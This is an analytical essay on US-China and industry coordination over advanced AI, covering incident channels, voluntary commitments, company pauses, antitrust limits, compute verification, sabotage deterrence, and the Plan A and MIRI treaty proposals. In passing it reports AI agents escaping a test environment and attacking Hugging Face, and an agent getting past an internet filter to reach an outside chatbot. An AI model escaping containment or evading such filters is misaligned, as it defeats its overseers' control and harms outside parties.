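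The dialogue between the U.S. and China on "super intelligence" commits them to very little. Each can see whether the other attends the talks and answers the phone, but not whether it is hiding an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the communication channel or what each side would have to report.

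A channel is also useful only once somebody knows what has happened. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the American law firm Holland & Knight. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power grid, the American government could have honestly denied any knowledge of the attack during that week.

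The dialogue may become more useful. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would move them from exchanging views to exchanging knowledge. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

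### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but little of what they reportedly agreed on AI is in writing. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), citing the official Xinhua news agency, reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump also called for cooperation, but it describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

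Bessent made the most concrete claim in a CNBC interview the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

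If Bessent is right, the understanding covers much more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer, because nobody has defined what counts as a "major" operation or what the person has to do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves 100 targets an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each, and a foreign inspector would struggle to tell whether that officer was judging each target or approving whatever the machine recommended.

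On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that people had to watch the technology carefully. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that he and Xi had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. That report is unconfirmed and hard to reconcile with the Chinese ministry's account, which includes no such mechanism.

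Three days before the meeting, the American Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's remote use of advanced chips. The restrictions limit AI development, but the United States imposed them on China without its agreement. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the understanding on military AI. He argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. The United States is therefore trying to reassure China about accidents while protecting a lead that gives China reason to worry.

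### Rules with legal force

The European Union has the strongest common rules. Under its AI Act, any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how the model works. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion, based on its estimated revenue in August 2026.

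The act binds American and Chinese companies that want European customers, even though their governments never agreed to it. But it doesn't limit how capable a model can be or how fast a company can improve it. A company could also keep its most dangerous model for internal use outside Europe.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. The treaty requires its parties to protect human rights and democracy when they use AI, but it lets them exempt national security and provides for no fines. In the United States, California has gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.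 The law makes some earlier voluntary promises compulsory, although a $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue.

### Do companies keep their promises?

In July 2023 seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed publicly. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting weights was only 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

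A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero, so these results are better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of how many promises the companies broke.

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that studied how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

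Companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul summit in 2024. Sixteen, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more joined later. By 2025 METR had counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether its models have crossed them, so a published framework is weak evidence that the company will stop.

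AI developers have sometimes published safety reports late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published a safety report on it only several weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

A company can also change its promise. From 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it dropped this unconditional pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. As in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a large lead can make pausing alone easier. The change shows that rivals could not have relied on the original pledge, because Anthropic was free to withdraw it without asking anyone, but it does not show that the company stopped caring about safety.

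Sharing information has been easier. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses in their models and attempts to misuse them. Several companies also let the British and American institutes test models before release. A company gives up fairly little this way and may learn something that protects its own products.

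### Pauses by one company and pauses by all

The most expensive restraint so far came in the summer of 2026, after agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. It later shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

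Each company paused on its own. Neither had promised the other to stop, and neither could check how much the other was still doing. Each also had its own reason to pause, because it needed to repair safeguards that had just failed. The pauses show that a company will accept delay when its own product has become a danger, but they do not show that it will fall behind for everyone's safety. A company that slows down alone also cannot remove the danger, as Fudenberg and Koh's model showed. A coordinated pause would require rivals to stop on the same terms and to know that the others had stopped.

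The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026 but was not binding. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed how developers could slow down together. Holland & Knight explains that he wanted to slow development, not halt it, until safety research could catch up. His reasons for acting now were that AI was speeding up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown existing safeguards to be inadequate.

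Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees, then coordinate the pace of development across the industry. Finally, governments would cooperate worldwide. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already had a strong reason to fix their models, because customers would not buy a dangerous product. That reason is weaker when the victims are not customers, as when agents attacked Hugging Face.

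Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. This is the step that needs no agreement about speed, but it could make such an agreement easier, because evaluators inside several companies might be able to confirm that each company was keeping to it.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. An auditor can check more than the public could under the 2023 commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not require anyone to slow down.

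### How competition law affects a joint slowdown

Competition law is one reason the pauses have remained separate. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can slow down by itself, and Congress could order all of them to slow down. But Holland & Knight warns that if rivals agree to slow down, a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and customers can claim three times their losses.

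AI companies that agree to slow down for safety may not be able to rely on their good intentions as a legal defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The association argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the court held that the association could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies that defended a slowdown by saying that racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

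Lawyers disagree about whether competition law would block an agreement among AI companies to slow down. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's competition division, argues that preventing a catastrophe eventually increases output. He thinks the law would protect such an agreement as a restriction needed for a legitimate purpose. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have weakened their position by talking about slowing down. According to Clubic, he suggests they could instead have written safety procedures together and treated slower releases as a side effect.

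A common safety standard can also break the law if companies agree not to exceed it. European regulators imposed fines of about $1 billion on carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed to do no better than the law required. An AI agreement would therefore be legally safer if it set a minimum and left every company free to do more.

Existing antitrust exemptions protect limited cooperation better than deep cooperation. A US law reduces antitrust penalties for some joint research projects, and a 2014 government statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement may not cover agreements on how fast to develop AI, how capable to make it or when to release it. A coordinated pause would require such agreements.

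AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that the companies want protection from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request a ruse. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of looking for an excuse to form a cartel.

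Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, thinks that genuine safety work is already legal and needs no exemption. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any company with a concern, and companies can ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. Antitrust law is therefore not a good reason for companies not to try. But an agreement on the speed of development carries the most legal risk, and a company that has doubts about slowing down can easily cite that risk as its reason for not signing.

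### A slow start, or only talk?

Sorted by depth, the main arrangements look like this.

| Depth | Arrangement | What the parties commit to | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Summits since 2023 | Discussing and studying risks | Nobody |
| Talking | American-Chinese dialogue | Exchanging views | Each side sees whether the other attends |
| Talking | Reported Shenzhen understanding | Human involvement in major military action | Nobody |
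| Information | American-Chinese incident channel | Alerting each other to incidents | Neither can detect a hidden incident |
| Information | Frontier Model Forum | Sharing weaknesses and threats | Other members, in part |
| Standards | Seoul commitments | Publishing risk thresholds and staying below them | Anyone can check publication, but not compliance |
| Standards | White House Accord | Internal controls and outside audits | An auditor, without legal penalties |
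| Binding rules | EU AI Act | Reducing serious risks and reporting incidents | The European Commission, with fines |

Those who see a slow start can point out that most of this list did not exist before November 2023, and that the heads of several leading AI companies have now said publicly that development should slow down. The Cold War rivals also began with modest steps, and they signed their ban on most nuclear tests less than two months after setting up their hotline. CBS News reported that analysts saw no breakthrough in September's American-Chinese summit but valued the working groups it created, because these could keep disputes from escalating.

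Sceptics reply that none of these arrangements has stopped anyone from building a more capable model. The American and Chinese governments also suspect each other's motives. Trump called fears of AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Both have since softened their language, but the American government still opposes international rules and restricts China's access to chips. Some companies also gain from looking responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in the same summer that they began to call for restraint, so investors were watching both.

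The sceptical reading fits the record better so far. Rivals gave up little in the steps they took together, and the largest sacrifices, such as OpenAI's pauses, came from companies acting alone. The EU's rules are a partial exception, but its members are not leading the race. This record does not rule out deeper agreement, since a hotline would also require little. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami, where they could put their understanding on military AI in writing. That would be a small step, because both governments already say they want humans in charge.

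## What could make deeper coordination possible?

Rivals might accept binding limits on AI if they could verify each other's compliance or credibly threaten to stop anyone who broke away. A share of the benefits or a serious accident might also persuade them.

Two groups have combined these ideas into complete designs for an agreement led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a story about how the two governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

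### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that nobody understands the dangers of AI well enough to define them in a ban, so inspectors would have to look for large training runs instead. Such runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than software. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, points out in *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories can make them. The largest data centres are easier to find because they use a power plant's worth of electricity, and sales records can help trace most of the remaining chips.

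*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests further checks. Suppliers of other specialised equipment could reveal a hidden data centre, cameras could show whether anyone had tampered with the chips, and inspectors could look for secret rooms by comparing a building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

Finding the chips does not show what they are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe a way to check this without giving away a company's secrets:

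1. A device on the data centre's network turns the data passing through it into short codes, which work like fingerprints.
2. The other side keeps the codes, which do not reveal the data.
3. The company later sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, then test whether the work broke the rules.
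5. Only the result leaves the building.

The codes prevent the company from substituting harmless records for the real ones. Inspectors would not have to test every record. If 1 per cent of the records came from a banned training run, testing 300 at random would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. But the method works only in data centres that inspectors know about, so governments would still need spies and whistleblowers to find the others.

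### How much of this is ready?

Harack and colleagues judged which agreements governments could have verified in July 2025, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing knowledge or chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
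| Detecting and responding to emergencies inside computers | No | Maybe |
| Limiting what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

A joint slowdown would require limits on what data centres compute, which nobody could verify in 2025. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might design and install network devices for verification in as little as several months. Some advanced chips already have security features that could produce codes for the same purpose, but adding new features would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace many of those in use. These estimates allow for rapid progress in algorithms and for training spread across many small sites, but they assume that governments want the system to work.

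The work has been slow. Alexander says Plan A's monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the project's own assessment found many essential systems did not exist. Core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring had not started or was not on track. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the American government and industry build prototypes and a fully verifiable data centre. The five-year estimate will remain an informed guess until somebody has built such a data centre and let skilled attackers try to fool it.

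### When a few chips are enough

Better algorithms would weaken any limit based on chips, because they would let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. MIRI's draft treaty exempts groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The exemption looks safe at first because the treaty also bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which would take 16 H100s about two years at full speed.

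But if better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, inspectors would have to lower the exemption from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years to catch the same models, and track single chips after three. Scher and colleagues add that one discovery can bring years of progress at once, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold, as much as two ordinary years of progress.

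A cheat could also split a training run among hidden groups of chips. A run that would take one group of 16 chips two years would take a hundred such groups about a week, if they worked together without losing any speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that such decentralised training would undermine checks on chips, though whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip could still expose it.

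Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to Alexander, it calculates that a government using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The length of that delay depends heavily on progress in algorithms. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, within four years 1.5 per cent of the chips could do as much as all of them can today. At 1.5-fold a year, this would take about ten years. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

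For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, though they dislike the idea. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that might hide banned research. The leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so watching them might be feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to notice.

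Plan A would slow progress in algorithms without stopping researchers from discussing their ideas. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that this was the plan's biggest weakness, because someone might publish a method that made superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that limits on what researchers may tell one another would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy might not save the agreement, because if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of such a method and either could use it in secret.

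### Threatening to disable a rival's project

States might also restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state that saw a rival nearing dominance would disable the rival's AI project, for example with a cyberattack. Expecting this, states would have little reason to seek dominance. The best evidence for the idea is that large AI projects depend on equipment that is hard to protect, and that major powers already have ways to attack it.

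A threat to sabotage AI projects is a weaker deterrent than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because a country that makes a failed bid for dominance through AI may lose only some data centres, while one that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities. Suppose a country counts dominance as a gain of 10 and the failure of its project as a loss of 1. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-eleven chance of finishing before anyone stops it. If dominance is worth only 3, the chance has to exceed one in four. The threat of sabotage therefore becomes less reliable as a lead becomes more decisive. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a prize this large would also make each side launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other could.

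A rival also has to recognise the attempt in time. Suppose one large project in fifty is a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies correctly identify 90 per cent of such bids but also raise a false alarm about 5 per cent of ordinary projects. Only about 27 per cent of their alarms would be genuine, so a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack projects that were no threat. Nobody knows exactly which capability would be decisive. Waiting for clear proof might mean acting too late, while acting early could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

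Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat works only if the important decision-makers on every side already believe in it, and there may always be someone who has not heard of it. They expect the threat to work only temporarily, because better chips and algorithms will make a dangerous project easier to build. A long stand-off might also make AI more dangerous, since each state would want systems that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals.

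*Superintelligence Strategy* answers the charge that it recommends attacks by saying that it describes a situation that may soon exist whether or not anyone wants it, much as Cold War strategists analysed mutual destruction without wanting a nuclear war. It also argues that careful management could discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation. This answers the charge fairly, but it does not solve the problem of false alarms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede, however, that an unrestrained race would also make escalation more likely.

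Deterrence looks more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. If inspections cut the share of ordinary projects that trigger false alarms from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, about 79 per cent of the alarms in the example would be genuine.

### Giving rivals a share

Alexander thinks China would agree to Plan A partly because it is behind, so a tie that both sides enforced would improve its position. Persuading the United States, which is ahead, would be harder. Under Plan A, American companies would share algorithms and Chinese companies would have time to catch up. Friedman objects that these are the terms Washington is least likely to accept, while China would regard a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

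The leader could instead keep its lead and promise to share what it gained. Suppose the follower has a 30 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, so racing is worth 30 to it, ignoring the danger. The leader offers it 40 to stop racing, to be paid after the leader wins. The follower should accept only if it is at least 75 per cent sure of being paid, and nobody could force a dominant leader to pay.

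The leader can avoid this problem by handing over chips or access to its best models now, but the follower could then use them to race harder if the agreement collapses. Friedman suggests relaxing export controls as long as China keeps its side of a narrower bargain. The United States could restore the controls if China cheated, but it could not take back the chips it had already sold.

Pooling resources may be easier. Harack and colleagues say that international institutions usually give their members enough information to check that nobody is misusing their contributions. Their example is the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany and four other countries put two industries essential to war under a common authority in the early 1950s. It shows that former enemies can share control of something vital, but its members were already on the same side in the Cold War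 and relied on American protection. The United States and China would each be pooling resources with the rival it feared most.

Shares that start equal might also not stay equal. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. If the two start at the same size, the American economy is about nine times as large as China's after ten years. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all the members could monitor.

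Sharing is more promising for countries that could not win the race. Plan A offers them data centres on their territory, access to the best AI and part of the wealth it creates. MIRI's draft lets only members own large groups of AI chips. Both resemble the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries gave up a weapon they were unlikely to build.

### What a serious incident might do

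Plan A relies on alarming events to change minds. In its scenario, several surprises like Claude Mythos Preview convince the American government that it has lost control of AI. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens only in a crisis and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape the future.

Some shocks have produced agreements quickly. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. By September, governments had negotiated a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that might affect others, and the Soviet Union signed it. But complying required little of those countries. The first Soviet atomic test in 1949 had the opposite effect, and five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue.

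The difference may be that Chernobyl showed people a danger any country with reactors might face, while the Soviet test showed them a rival's strength. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* similarly argues that the Cold War rivals could cooperate because both saw that a nuclear launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating.

An AI incident could reveal both how dangerous and how powerful AI is. Suppose a government values peace at 1 and winning the race safely at 1.5, and thinks that racing alone would end well 95 per cent of the time. Racing is then worth about 1.4, so it races. An accident that lowers this estimate to 60 per cent makes racing worth only 0.9, so restraint becomes the better choice if its rival also holds back. But if the same accident shows that AI is more powerful than the government thought, the value it places on winning may rise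 to 2. Racing is then worth 1.2, so the government still races, even though it now thinks racing is more dangerous.

Events in 2026 fit both possibilities. After the attack on Hugging Face, the American and Chinese governments promised to create their incident channel, but the United States later tightened its restrictions on chips. The attack may have had little to do with either government's decision, and it was far less serious than the disasters people fear. A worse incident might be harder to trace, and if each government blamed the other, they would probably be less willing to negotiate.

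### Comparing the two designs

The two plans start with the same countries and rely on many of the same checks, but they disagree about how long to wait.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Parties** | United States and China, with other countries as observers who share the benefits | United States and China on a governing council, with all other countries invited to join |
| **Limits** | A ceiling on AI capability that both countries raise together | No training run above 10²⁴ operations, and restrictions on research |
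| **Checks** | Nearly all chips in data centres that both countries audit | Larger groups of chips in declared sites, with inspectors, interviews and protection for whistleblowers |
| **Penalties** | Each country could destroy data centres that the other relies on | Sanctions first, then sabotage or military force as a last resort |
| **End** | Superintelligence in about 2040 | When the dangers are under control, possibly after decades |

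Under Plan A, companies would keep improving AI in the early 2030s and then pause at about the level of the most brilliant people. They would spend several years using this AI, inside guarded data centres, to work out how to make stronger systems safe. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI at this level could be trusted with that work or could do it quickly. They would limit training to 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing models but could not improve them much with further training.

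MIRI's draft is more precise about enforcement. Countries would have 120 days to gather their larger groups of chips at declared sites. Anyone training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If the governing council ordered an inspection of a suspicious place, the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

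The same draft would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself, because every such inspection needs the consent of the whole council, which at first consists of those two countries. Each could still watch the other with its own spies and satellites, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. But a government that was leaving in order to race would have a strong incentive not to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building a bomb.

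The penalties in Plan A raise a different problem. Friedman says the plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could easily destroy them. He warns that this could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. A country that lost its data centres might have no reserve comparable to nuclear submarines.

Friedman's main objection is political. An American president cannot put such a plan into effect alone, because Congress passes the laws, courts protect the companies' property and the Senate has to approve treaties. China's leaders might understand the risk and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have essential parts of the chip industry and would want something in return for joining. Friedman would begin with narrower steps, such as limited access to declared civilian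 data centres and joint tests for specific dangers. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they too propose to build up to it in stages.

### How likely is a binding agreement?

Plan A probably won't happen, according to the people who proposed it. Friedman reports that they individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance, and put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. Together, these figures imply about a 2 to 8 per cent chance that the agreement comes into force and is still working properly ten years later.

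These estimates are for one ambitious plan, so the chance of some binding agreement between the United States and China should be higher. A binding promise to report serious incidents, for example, would not require either country to slow down.

The estimate of failure also matters for MIRI's treaty. A 48 per cent chance of failure in ten years is about 6 per cent a year, which would give an agreement only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. Plan A treats this fragility as a reason to use the time quickly, while Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might be too short to make superintelligence safe.
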